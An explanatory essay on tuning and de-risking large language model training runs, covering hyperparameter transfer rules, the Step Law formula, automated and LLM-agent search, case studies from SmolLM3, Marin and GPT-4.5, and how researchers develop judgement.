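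A model's width is roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Each unit in a layer with n inputs x₁ to xₙ computes the sum of wᵢxᵢ. Each update, AdamW changes each weight wᵢ by about the learning rate η. The gradient for wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ, so on similar inputs the changes all push the sum in the same direction. The sum moves by about η(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), which grows in proportion to n. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles how much each update changes the unit's output, and a learning rate that worked in the small model may make the large one diverge. Halving the rate brings the change back to about its size in the small model.

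The random starting weights need a different correction. They don't all push the same way, so their sum grows only with the square root of n, and dividing their variance by the increase in width keeps it steady. For a model m times wider, the main rules in the version by Mlodozeniec and colleagues are:

| Parameters | Variance at the start | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
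| Hidden weights | ÷ m | ÷ m | × m |
| Output weights | ÷ m² | ÷ m | × m |

Suppose a team finds that a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1 work best for a small model. To train a model eight times wider, the team divides the learning rate for the hidden weights by eight, to 0.001, and multiplies their weight decay by eight, to 0.8. The product of the two stays the same, so old updates fade at the same speed. The input embeddings keep their original settings.

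In theory, the rules work because both models approximate the same infinitely wide model. If both are close enough to it, they behave alike, and the same settings work best for both. Under the ordinary rules for setting up a network, the numbers inside it grow without bound as the width increases, and some alternatives stop the network from learning useful features, but μP avoids both problems.

μP covers only width, and a main run is also deeper, longer and usually has larger batches. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so later work scales down each contribution as the number of layers grows. Researchers have disagreed about how much. Dey and colleagues (2025) reported that transfer got worse when they divided by the square root of the increase in depth, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this worked about as well as dividing by the full increase.

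The rule for batch size follows from treating the noise in the gradients as a random walk. After K steps of size η, a random walk has typically wandered a distance of about η√K. A batch κ times larger leaves K/κ steps, so multiplying η by √κ keeps the distance the same. Training for κ times as many updates with the same batch size calls for dividing η by √κ, a rule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues support mainly by experiment. Together, for a model of fixed size:

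new learning rate = old learning rate × √(increase in batch size ÷ increase in tokens)

With 16 times as many tokens and batches four times larger, the learning rate should halve. They rescale weight decay by the same factor.

The researchers tested the full set of rules by tuning a model with 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens, with separate settings for each of 13 types of component. A model with the best single set of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then used both versions, without retuning, in a run with about 600 times the compute, and the advantage of separate settings shrank to 1.32 times. They don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or whether large models gain less from separate settings.

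When the rules fit the model, researchers don't have to guess how a setting changes with size. They still have to check the fit, because small changes to the architecture can matter. QK-norm, the stabilising technique that Hugging Face rejected for SmolLM3, needed its own rule because it shares parameters across parts of a layer whose number grows as the model widens. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a minor mistake in how the earlier rules scaled ε for the input embeddings, which was enough to make their implementation fail a standard check. They tested one dataset, one optimiser and one shape of schedule, and expect the rule for longer training to fail at very large batch sizes.

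### Fitting a formula to the best settings

A team can also skip the theory, find the best settings for many small models by brute force, and fit a curve. Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, did this with 3,700 models and nearly a million GPU-hours, about three and a half times as many as SmolLM3's main run. Their result, which they named Step Law, is:

η = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

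B = 0.58 · D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, not counting the embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives:

η = 1.79 × (10⁹)^(−0.713) × (10¹¹)^0.307 ≈ 0.0016

B = 0.58 × (10¹¹)^0.571 ≈ 1.1 million tokens

The researchers had kept this case out of the fit, so their grid of 120 models could serve as a test. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the best in the grid, while those from four earlier formulas missed the best by 0.4% to 1%. On a loss of 2.3, a 0.9% error is about 0.02, which is more than twice the seed noise measured for a 300-million-parameter model and easily enough to hide a useful improvement.

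The batch size depends only on the amount of data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) relates this to the gradient noise scale, the ratio of random error to useful signal in the gradients. The noise scale changes mostly during training and much less with the model's width.

Step Law also stayed accurate when Li and colleagues changed the model architecture and the training data. The best settings barely changed across six differently shaped models of the same size. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the best with three other data mixtures, including one that was 57% code, and within 0.5% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. So a new data mixture may be less of a problem for this formula than one might expect.

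The schedule matters more. To derive Step Law, Li and colleagues ended training at a fixed learning rate of 0.00001. When they instead ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, as many developers do, the best peak was lower. A team that combines Step Law's peak with a schedule from another source could therefore get a worse result than it would expect from either source.

Extrapolating to much longer runs is another problem. For 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, as in SmolLM3, Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.003 and batches of about 16 million tokens. Hugging Face used 0.0002 and 2.3 million. The smaller batch explains part of the difference, but after a square-root correction for batch size, Step Law's learning rate is still about six times Hugging Face's. The formula may fail at 110 times more data than the longest runs it was fitted to, or SmolLM3's learning rate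 may have been too low. Someone planning a similar run has to choose between the two learning rates, and most would presumably trust the one that has already produced a working model.

The formulas also conflict with the transfer rules. With ten times as much data, Step Law doubles the learning rate and makes the batch 3.7 times larger. For the same changes in data and batch size, the rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues cuts the learning rate by 39%. Li and colleagues kept weight decay fixed while Mlodozeniec and colleagues rescaled it, which might explain part of the difference. An earlier formula from researchers at Microsoft also lowers the learning rate as data grows.

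Scaling laws for hyperparameters typically assume that the best setting follows a power law. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead models the loss as a function of model size, number of updates and batch size, and derives the best batch size from that function. The same function can be used to estimate how much worse a different batch size would be, which is useful because the best one may not suit the available hardware.

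Neither approach covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so researchers have less guidance when tuning these runs. The data changes as the model improves, so there is no fixed dataset size D to put into Step Law, and the aim is a higher reward rather than a lower loss on existing text.

### Letting a program search

On a small model, a program can run the trials. Random search tries settings at random within chosen ranges. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one, balancing settings predicted to do well against settings whose results are uncertain. One version, TPE, sorts past trials into a better and a worse group and proposes settings more typical of the better group.

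Another way to save compute is to stop poor trials early. Suppose a program starts 16 trials, drops the worse half after 1 unit of compute each, and halves the remaining trials again each time their length doubles. One trial reaches the full 16 units, and the whole search takes 48 units instead of the 256 needed to run every trial in full. Hyperband builds on this idea.

Early stopping relies on the leading trial staying ahead. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate is falling, so a program that judged them halfway could discard the eventual winner. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned each component separately, the region where training stayed stable had a jagged edge that the statistical models used in Bayesian optimisation failed to predict. They got better results by making small random changes to the best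 settings found so far.

In 2026, a much simpler kind of search became popular. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, in which a language model agent edits the code that trains a small model. Each version of the code trains the model for five minutes and measures its loss on text kept out of training. The agent then builds on the best version so far. Because it edits code, the agent can change the architecture or the optimiser as well as numerical hyperparameters.

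Andrej Karpathy had tuned his set-up by hand for months. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, an agent found adjustments he had missed in one night, some of which interacted with each other. The Vietnamese outlet Znews, in *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI*, reports that a two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together made training 11% more efficient on a larger model. The 11% gain on the larger model is more convincing than the count of 20, which may include some lucky runs.

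Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that companies such as Google have used for years. He answered that the older methods were far weaker than a model that can write code, learn from earlier experiments and look up ideas online.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on Karpathy's own task. The researchers gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each and repeated every search with three seeds. Most methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers had chosen. The table shows the average best loss, in bits per byte of text, and the share of trials that crashed from lack of memory. CMA-ES is another classical method, which samples settings from a normal distribution and shifts that distribution towards the best results.

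| Method | Best loss | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 | – |
| Language model choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models on their own still fall short of the best classical methods. The evidence is strong for a model limited to the 14 settings, which barely improved on the starting point because it kept trying similar values. But the gap between TPE and Claude editing the code is only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, so those two are effectively tied.

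The combination of CMA-ES and Claude did best, though with three seeds its margin was barely distinguishable from noise. In one trial, a smaller language model in the same role replaced a proposed batch size of 133,143 tokens with 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and chose a type of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES could learn such things only by trial and error. However, in the one search the researchers examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES.

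Other comparisons also show that the set-up matters. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a language model scored 0.554 on hyperparameter tuning when it worked as an agent and 0.519 when researchers only prompted it for settings. On the 30 tuning tasks in *AgentHPOBench* (2026), random search scored 0.325, TPE 0.298, and a method that adds early stopping to Bayesian optimisation 0.291, while four small open models scored between 0.089 and 0.134. Random search also scored highest of the three conventional methods on the three reinforcement-learning tasks. Its overall lead over TPE was within the margin of error, so more sophisticated search methods may help little when a team can run only a few trials.

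Newer models are better at related work. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect asked 18 models to improve the optimiser for a small language model, a broader task than tuning hyperparameters. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. The conclusions Ferreira and colleagues drew from Opus 4.6 may therefore already be out of date.

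All these methods automate the choice of the next trial. People still choose what to measure, and usually the ranges to search and the size of the proxy model. Karpathy's own condition, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the metric must be "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or have a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. A main run can meet this condition only through a proxy. An agent can find the best settings for five minutes of training, but a person has to judge whether they will still be good for a month of training.

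### When tuning decides which idea wins

Tuning also affects the choice of ideas. Suppose a team compares a new method with its existing one, the baseline. Each has a lowest possible loss under ideal settings, and a penalty for however far its actual settings are from ideal. So:

measured gain = true gain + baseline's penalty − new method's penalty

Researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. The baseline then loses more performance to poor tuning, which makes the new method appear better than it is.

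Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, but Wen and colleagues found that several of them used a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Its settings came from GPT-3 and included a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters.

To compare the optimisers fairly, the researchers tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one AdamW example, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Without those two changes to AdamW, a fully tuned new method that was no better would have appeared to win by 0.035, about four times the seed noise in the earlier example.

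The study measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the alternative needed. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1 times, and they no longer improved benchmark scores. The fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. That is a long extrapolation, and Kimi K2, a far larger Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

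The error can also go the other way, against the new idea, because a strict ablation keeps the hyperparameters that the team tuned for the old component. Lion, an optimiser that updates parameters in a similar way to AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. A team that tested Lion at 0.1 might have rejected it because of an unsuitable weight decay rather than a flaw in the optimiser.

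Tuning both sides fully would remove the bias, but it multiplies the number of runs. Wen and colleagues reduced the work by finding out which settings needed retuning as models and datasets grew. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. They then fitted formulas for these settings, much as Li and colleagues had, and predicted AdamW's settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. A team with a new optimiser has no such list and must decide how much compute to use on tuning an idea that may turn out to be useless.

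Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree about which optimiser is better. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that Mars, a modified AdamW, beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Mars works by reducing noise, which is worst in small batches, and Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, apparently on one to eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues had more hardware and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. If they are right about batch size, the better optimiser depends partly on how many processors a team has.

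## Deciding which de-risking runs to make before a large run

By the time a team has chosen its ideas and hyperparameters, it has tested most of them on small models. The main run can still fail, because it combines them all, lasts far longer than any test and uses far more hardware. De-risking runs imitate some of these conditions in advance. They take compute that the team could use for new ideas or the main run, so the team has to decide which failures are likely enough to test for.

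### What the runs test for

Training instability becomes more frequent as models grow, according to Hugging Face, so a design that trains smoothly at small scale may diverge in the main run. Changes that work separately may also interfere with each other, the data may contain faults, and hardware or software may behave differently under a heavier load.

A small test is sometimes enough to catch a fault before a large run. Two faults slowed SmolLM3's training after launch. The storage problem would have appeared only with the full 24-terabyte dataset loaded, but the data loader's slowdowns appeared even on a single machine with eight GPUs. A short test on one such machine, configured for the main run's planned number of steps, would probably have caught the slowdowns with very little compute.

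Other faults appear only late in training. Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments as it runs them, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.75 trillion tokens. While the main run continued, the team trained a copy from a saved checkpoint, lowering the learning rate much further than before to see whether this would make the model easier to fine-tune. The training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimiser and removing weight decay didn't help. The team then tracked the size of the weights in each part of the model and found those in the output layer were growing out of control.

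Z-loss, a small penalty on large outputs, fixed this, and the team added it before the final phase of the main run. The team had initially left it out because training was stable without it. A short run from random parameters would have looked just as stable.

A team can put off some decisions until the main run is under way, then test the options on copies of a checkpoint. Hugging Face chose data for SmolLM3's later stages by taking the model at about 7 trillion tokens and training copies of it on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the full run.

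### When a test is worth its compute

A simple rule weighs what a test can save against what it costs. The team should make the test if:

p · d · L − (1 − p) · f · G > cost of the test

Here p is the chance that the plan has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the test reveals the flaw, and L is the loss the team avoids by catching it. If there is no flaw, f is the chance that the test raises a false alarm, and G is the gain the team loses by dropping a good change as a result.

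Suppose the main run costs 100 units and an undetected flaw would waste all of it, so L = 100. Let f = 0.05 and G = 20. A small test costs 1 unit and reveals 20% of flaws, and a larger one costs 4 units and reveals 60%. The table shows the value of each test minus its cost.

| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | Small test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.95 | −1.95 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 7.2 |

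When the chance p of a flaw is 10%, for example, the larger test is worth 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 − 4 = 1.1. The larger test has a positive expected value when p is above about 8%, and the small test when p is above about 9.5%. So a team that estimates p at 7% should launch without testing, while one that estimates it at 9% should make the larger test. Nobody can measure p that precisely. A laboratory makes few main runs, and each differs from the last, so experienced people have to estimate p from how far the new plan departs from what has worked before.

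Researchers can start by counting the untested changes in the large run. If each change has an independent 1% chance of ruining the run, the total risk is 4.9% with five changes and 9.6% with ten. A 9.6% risk is enough to justify a larger de-risking run.

Researchers also need judgement to interpret the results. At p = 10%, the larger test finds a real flaw in 6% of cases and raises a false alarm in 4.5%, so 43% of its alarms are false, compared with 69% for the small test. A pass on the small test only lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8.6%. Running the larger test after that pass would be worth 0.2 units, or less if it tends to miss the same flaws.

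L is often smaller than the compute needed for the whole run, because a team may notice a problem partway through. SmolLM3's restart and the debugging around it took 46,080 GPU-hours, about 17% as much as the main run. With L = 17 in the example, the larger test would be worth running only if p were above about 45%. Close monitoring can therefore replace some tests, provided the team has something to compare the run with, as Hugging Face did in SmolLM2.

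Testing also leaves a team with fewer possible causes to check when a run goes wrong, a benefit the rule doesn't account for. Having fewer to check helped Hugging Face find and fix SmolLM3's seed bug within a day of noticing the poor scores.

### Testing changes singly or together

Testing ten changes one at a time, as Hugging Face advises, takes 11 runs, including the baseline. Testing every pair would take another 45.

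Testing changes one at a time can reject changes that only work together. To choose data for the end of training, Marin ran short tests in which it replaced 30% of its ordinary data with something else. The model did worse on benchmark tasks than with ordinary data alone when the 30% came from sources usually considered high quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, and also when it came from FLAN, a collection of practice tasks with answers. A team that tested each source only on its own would have dropped both, but using 15% of each gave the best results. Marin's explanation is that high-quality prose contains few multiple-choice questions and similar formats, which FLAN restores.

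Marin still left FLAN out of its first real attempt at this phase because the team distrusted FLAN's repetitive templates, and it left out some synthetic mathematics data for similar reasons. When the team later added these datasets in short runs, the score on a school mathematics test rose from 51% to 61%, while FLAN made no difference to the score on a general knowledge test. The team was wrong to distrust the mathematics data but may have been right about FLAN.

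Testing many changes together is more efficient when each is unlikely to cause trouble. For ten changes with a 1% risk each, ignoring false alarms, ten small tests would use 10 units and avoid an expected loss of 2, while one larger test of the whole bundle would use 4 units and avoid an expected loss of 5.7.

A bundle can hide a bad change, though. If one change raises the benchmark score by 3 points and another lowers it by 2, the team sees a gain of 1 and keeps both. If the bundle fails, the team can find the bad change by repeatedly splitting the changes in half, which takes about four more runs for ten changes, but this only works if a single change caused the failure. When two changes are harmful only in combination, splitting may separate them, and both halves will pass.

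Hugging Face suggests a leave-one-out analysis for teams with enough compute. The team trains a model with all the changes, then repeats the run with a different change removed each time. This exposes a change that lowers the score by 2 points, but it is misleading when two changes have the same benefit. If either change is enough to prevent an instability, removing just one does no harm, so both look useless. A team that then removed both would bring the instability back.

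### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had reason to think that p was high for GPT-4.5. In a video about the run, quoted by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains that the company couldn't train the model on the same system as GPT-4. It needed more compute than any one cluster had available, so it had to spread the training over several.

According to the video, the team made "a number of very large de-risking runs" before the main run. A test using 4% of the main run's compute, like the larger one in the example, would have taken about 3.5 million GPU-hours at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, more than twelve times SmolLM3's entire main run. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a software company's summary of the video, adds that the computing system's limits directly influenced the model's architecture. Testing the two separately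 would therefore have missed part of the risk.

The team still had problems to fix after launch. As Lockwood reads it, training at first performed far below predictions. The staff recall that the estimated time to completion fell from about two years as they fixed the faults. They also had to deal with crashes as rare as one every thousand steps.

A member of the team said that about half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine, and that otherwise they wouldn't have been looking closely enough. These alarms came during the main run, but the same trade-off applies to the tests before it. A team that responds to weaker signals catches more real faults but also investigates more false alarms.

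### Yolo runs

Some researchers skip most of this testing. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* reproduces a post by Jason Wei about the "yolo runs" (from "you only live once") he had seen at OpenAI. In a yolo run, a researcher trains an ambitious new model without extensively testing its components first, and relies mainly on intuition to choose hyperparameters and foresee problems. Wei prefers to change one thing at a time, but he had several times seen a yolo run produce a state-of-the-art model on the first or second try.

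Wei points out that a yolo run should be very unlikely to succeed, because a single bad hyperparameter can ruin it. If a run depends on ten independent decisions that must all be right, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of success on the first try and 58% within two tries. At 80%, the chances are 11% and 20%. Wei thinks that people who can make these runs succeed are worth 10 to 100 ordinary researchers. A modest gap in judgement is enough to produce a tenfold gap in success, since someone who gets each decision right about 71% of the time would succeed roughly a tenth as often as someone who does so 90% of the time. In practice, many settings don't have to be exact, so real yolo runs should be somewhat easier than this example.

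The start-up Reka had to use yolo runs. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, its co-founder Yi Tay describes the systematic method as testing at 1 billion parameters, then 8, 64 and 300 billion, and keeping the winners at each size. Reka had far too little compute for that, so it ran very few ablations, changed many variables at once, and trained Reka Flash, a 21-billion-parameter model. Tay credits the team's earlier experience, from which they knew which options they could ignore.

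Reka limited the risk of its large runs. Tay told Latent Space that Reka first tested models with about 4 billion parameters, because an erratic loss at that size means the large model will be bad too. The team also built the architecture mostly from proven components, many of which he had tested at Google. He was confident of reaching a target within a few tries, but not on the first.

Skipping tests makes most sense when a team can repeat the run if it fails. Wei's praise for success on the "first or second try" presupposes that a second try is possible, which it hardly is when a run occupies tens of thousands of GPUs for three months or more.

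### A flaw that earlier runs did not reveal

Marin's next model, with 32 billion parameters, shows how a sensible reading of earlier runs can go wrong. The team considered adding QK-norm to keep training stable, but decided against it because the 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it.

The new run had many more loss spikes than the old one. Some outside experts said the run was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable because the loss recovered quickly. Marin reports that it was also reassured by the loss, which was far lower than its other models had reached with the same compute. The team tried limiting the size of updates and skipping suspicious ones, which softened the spikes but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer control them.

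At that point, the team tried to save the run without changing the model. It rebuilt the optimiser's internal state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then switched optimiser to Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb. Finally, it added QK-norm to the partly trained model. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again. Starting over would have thrown away 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about 40% of the finished model's total.

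The Marin team blames its own hubris and says it should have tested QK-norm earlier. A short test at 32 billion parameters might well have shown fewer spikes with QK-norm, but the team would still have had to decide whether brief spikes are worth worrying about, and the experts disagreed on that. Hugging Face's rule, never to change anything without testing that it helps, works badly for a safeguard like QK-norm, whose main benefit may come trillions of tokens into a run. Marin could have adopted QK-norm because other laboratories had already reported that it prevents spikes in large models. It may not have been strictly necessary, though, since Meta seems to have trained much larger models without it.

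By contrast, moving the Marin 32B run to an older type of Google processor went well, though it might have seemed riskier. The team changed the software only slightly and lost no performance, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The team also had to discard the first version of the run's final phase, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens, because of two problems with the data. It included questions from a mathematics benchmark, and a poor shuffling method apparently fed the model long stretches of similar data. Training on benchmark questions would normally inflate the score, but these were in a different format from the test, and the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team fixed both problems and repeated the phase, and the mathematics score rose from 55% to 69%, though some of the gain may have come from better mathematics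 data. The team could have found the benchmark questions by searching the files, without training anything.

### The missing failures

Accounts as frank as Marin's are rare. When the company Imbue published details in 2024 of how it had trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Latent Space suggested that nobody had released anything as instructive since Meta's OPT-175B in 2022. Meta had published its on-call engineers' logs from that run, including the problems they dealt with.

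It is hard to judge how often yolo runs work. Suppose 20 teams each make one with a 10% chance of success. On average, two will succeed, and the other 18 will have little reason to publish. Wei saw several successes but doesn't say how many failures there were, and Tay was describing models that his own company was promoting.

Smooth runs are hard to interpret too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models that finished training with no loss spikes, the largest after 17 trillion tokens. The developers may have removed the risks beforehand, or the risks may have been small to begin with, and the loss curve would look the same either way.

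One remedy is to publish predictions before the results are known. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin announced an expected loss of 2.252 before it trained a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model had a lower loss than predicted, but outsiders would have known if the run had failed. A laboratory could similarly record its estimate of p before each large run. After enough runs, it could check whether the plans its experts had called risky failed more often.

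## How researchers acquire judgement and pass it on

If some researchers are worth 10 to 100 ordinary ones, as Jason Wei thinks, companies have a strong reason to train more of them. Such people might still be scarce because the skill takes unusual talent, or because few people get the experience that teaches it. Employers may also be paying for something else that looks like judgement, such as inside knowledge or past success that came from luck.

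### When intuition becomes reliable

In 2009, the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. To their surprise, they agreed on most points. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* treats intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation calls up a pattern from memory. This works only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

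Chess meets both conditions. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first, and experienced experts have done no better at it than newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

In some environments, called "wicked", people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

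Experts also tend to be better at some tasks in their field than at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one.

### Lessons from ablations and main runs

Small ablations meet the two conditions fairly well. Hugging Face's took about a day and a half each, and a team can run several at once. The main difficulty is noise, so a researcher needs many results to learn anything reliable. In the earlier calculation, two researchers picked the better of two ideas 60% and 75% of the time. Each would have to make about 76 such choices, and learn the true answers, before the expected gap between their records reached twice its standard error. A team that runs 100 ablations for one model could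 reach that number in months.

At one main run a year, it would take 76 years. Main runs also give unclear feedback, because each tests hundreds of decisions at once. Hugging Face, for example, still can't be certain that NoPE helped SmolLM3. Someone who has worked on several successful main runs may have learned a lot about crashes and loss spikes, but very little about which of the team's ideas were good.

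Feedback can also be missing or misleading. A team that drops every idea that fails in a proxy run never finds out which of them would have worked at scale, so it gets no evidence against its trust in small tests. A team that runs each test only once will mistake noise for real effects. Expertise can also be patchy, because a feel for small models may not extend to large ones. Marin's team wrongly relied on its experience with smaller models when it left out QK-norm.

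Most evidence about how researchers learn is testimony, but Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured one small part of that learning in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*. They gave 31 people up to two hours each to tune 15 hyperparameters of the same image-recognition network, with identical hardware and random seeds. The participants' months of experience had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the accuracy they reached.

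The researchers counted anyone with more than nine months' experience as an expert, so people seem to learn basic tuning quickly. Much of the benefit of experience came from avoiding terrible settings. Final accuracy across all participants averaged 56% with a standard deviation of 26 points, while the experts' results differed by up to 5 points. Most experienced participants began with the default values for the optional settings, while novices changed them straight away, often by guessing. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50%, and a colleague could explain that habit in one sentence.

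This was one small task, and experience may not have caused all of the difference. Anand and colleagues recruited experienced people through a deep learning course and novices through posters and emails, so the groups probably differed in other ways. The study also did not cover main runs. Even *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a much harder test of how well people and AI models direct experiments, uses tasks with quick feedback.

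### Learning from a mentor

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, thinks people mostly learn research taste, though talent helps. He compares learning it to training a network. New researchers start with bad intuitions and improve by seeing how research decisions turn out, but they see few outcomes. Feedback on a plot or an experiment may take minutes or days, while feedback on the choice of a research problem can take months or years. Nanda therefore expects people to develop good taste in experiments well before they become good at choosing problems.

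A good mentor can help a student develop judgement faster. Nanda likens a mentor's advice to labelled training data, and learning alone to slow reinforcement learning. He suggests that a student predict the mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking whether to run experiment A or B. If the prediction is wrong, the student should ask why and repeat the mentor's reasoning back until both agree that the student understands it.

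If testing an idea takes a month and a mentor can assess ten ideas in an hour, the mentor's verdicts arrive about 7,000 times faster than experimental results, but they are less reliable. Suppose a mentor's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the true value of ideas, and a student's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the mentor's. If the student has learned only from the mentor, the student's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the true value. Even a student who learned to match the mentor's ratings perfectly could not exceed 0.7 without some other source of evidence.

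Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their research intuitions long before those intuitions are any good, which fits what Kahneman and Klein found in other professions. He recommends writing down predictions and reviewing them afterwards. He bases all this on his experience as a mentor, without measurements of students who did and didn't follow the advice. His field also relies less on huge training runs than frontier model development does, and he believes that taste often transfers poorly between fields.

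### Judgement that goes out of date

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut describes taste as a stock that people build up by observing experiments, either directly or through other people's accounts. The stock loses value because people forget, and because research moves into areas where old lessons no longer hold. His description is verbal, but a simple equation captures the main idea:

next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + a × experiments observed

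Here δ is the share of a person's stock of judgement lost each year, and a is how much they learn from each experiment. If both stay constant, the stock settles at a × experiments per year ÷ δ. Nobody has measured δ. If it were 30%, someone who stopped following experiments would keep 70% of their judgement after one year and 34% after three.

Limited access to experiments could explain why good research judgement is scarce, even if talent is not. Few companies can afford experiments on frontier models, so few people see the results, and those who leave gradually lose their advantage. A company can't fix the shortage just by adding staff. In Sourbut's view, it needs people who learn unusually well from each experiment, and it must be organised to make good use of what they know.

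More experiments don't necessarily produce better judgement, though, because they also advance the frontier. If δ rises in proportion to the number of experiments, the two effects cancel out, and the long-run stock of judgement depends only on how much people learn from each experiment. Some lessons must also last longer than others. Repeating runs with different seeds will probably still be good practice in twenty years, but a feel for AdamW's learning rate loses much of its value once a team switches optimisers.

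### Passing judgement on

Experts often struggle to explain what they know. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". It also cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished between tacit knowledge that comes from the body and tacit knowledge that comes from society. Apprenticeship is a good way to pass on the second kind. By sitting in on decisions, a newcomer can see which odd results senior colleagues ignore and which make them stop a run, even if the colleagues couldn't write down a rule.

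Apprenticeship is slow and requires jobs for beginners. According to Fortune (2025), several reports suggested that entry-level hiring across the technology industry was collapsing. If AI companies also stop hiring beginners, they may have fewer experienced people later.

Some tacit knowledge can become explicit with effort. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a course for new staff. A laboratory could interview people who watch loss curves in the same way. When outside experts disagreed about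 Marin's loss spikes, an interviewer could have asked each of them which past runs they had in mind.

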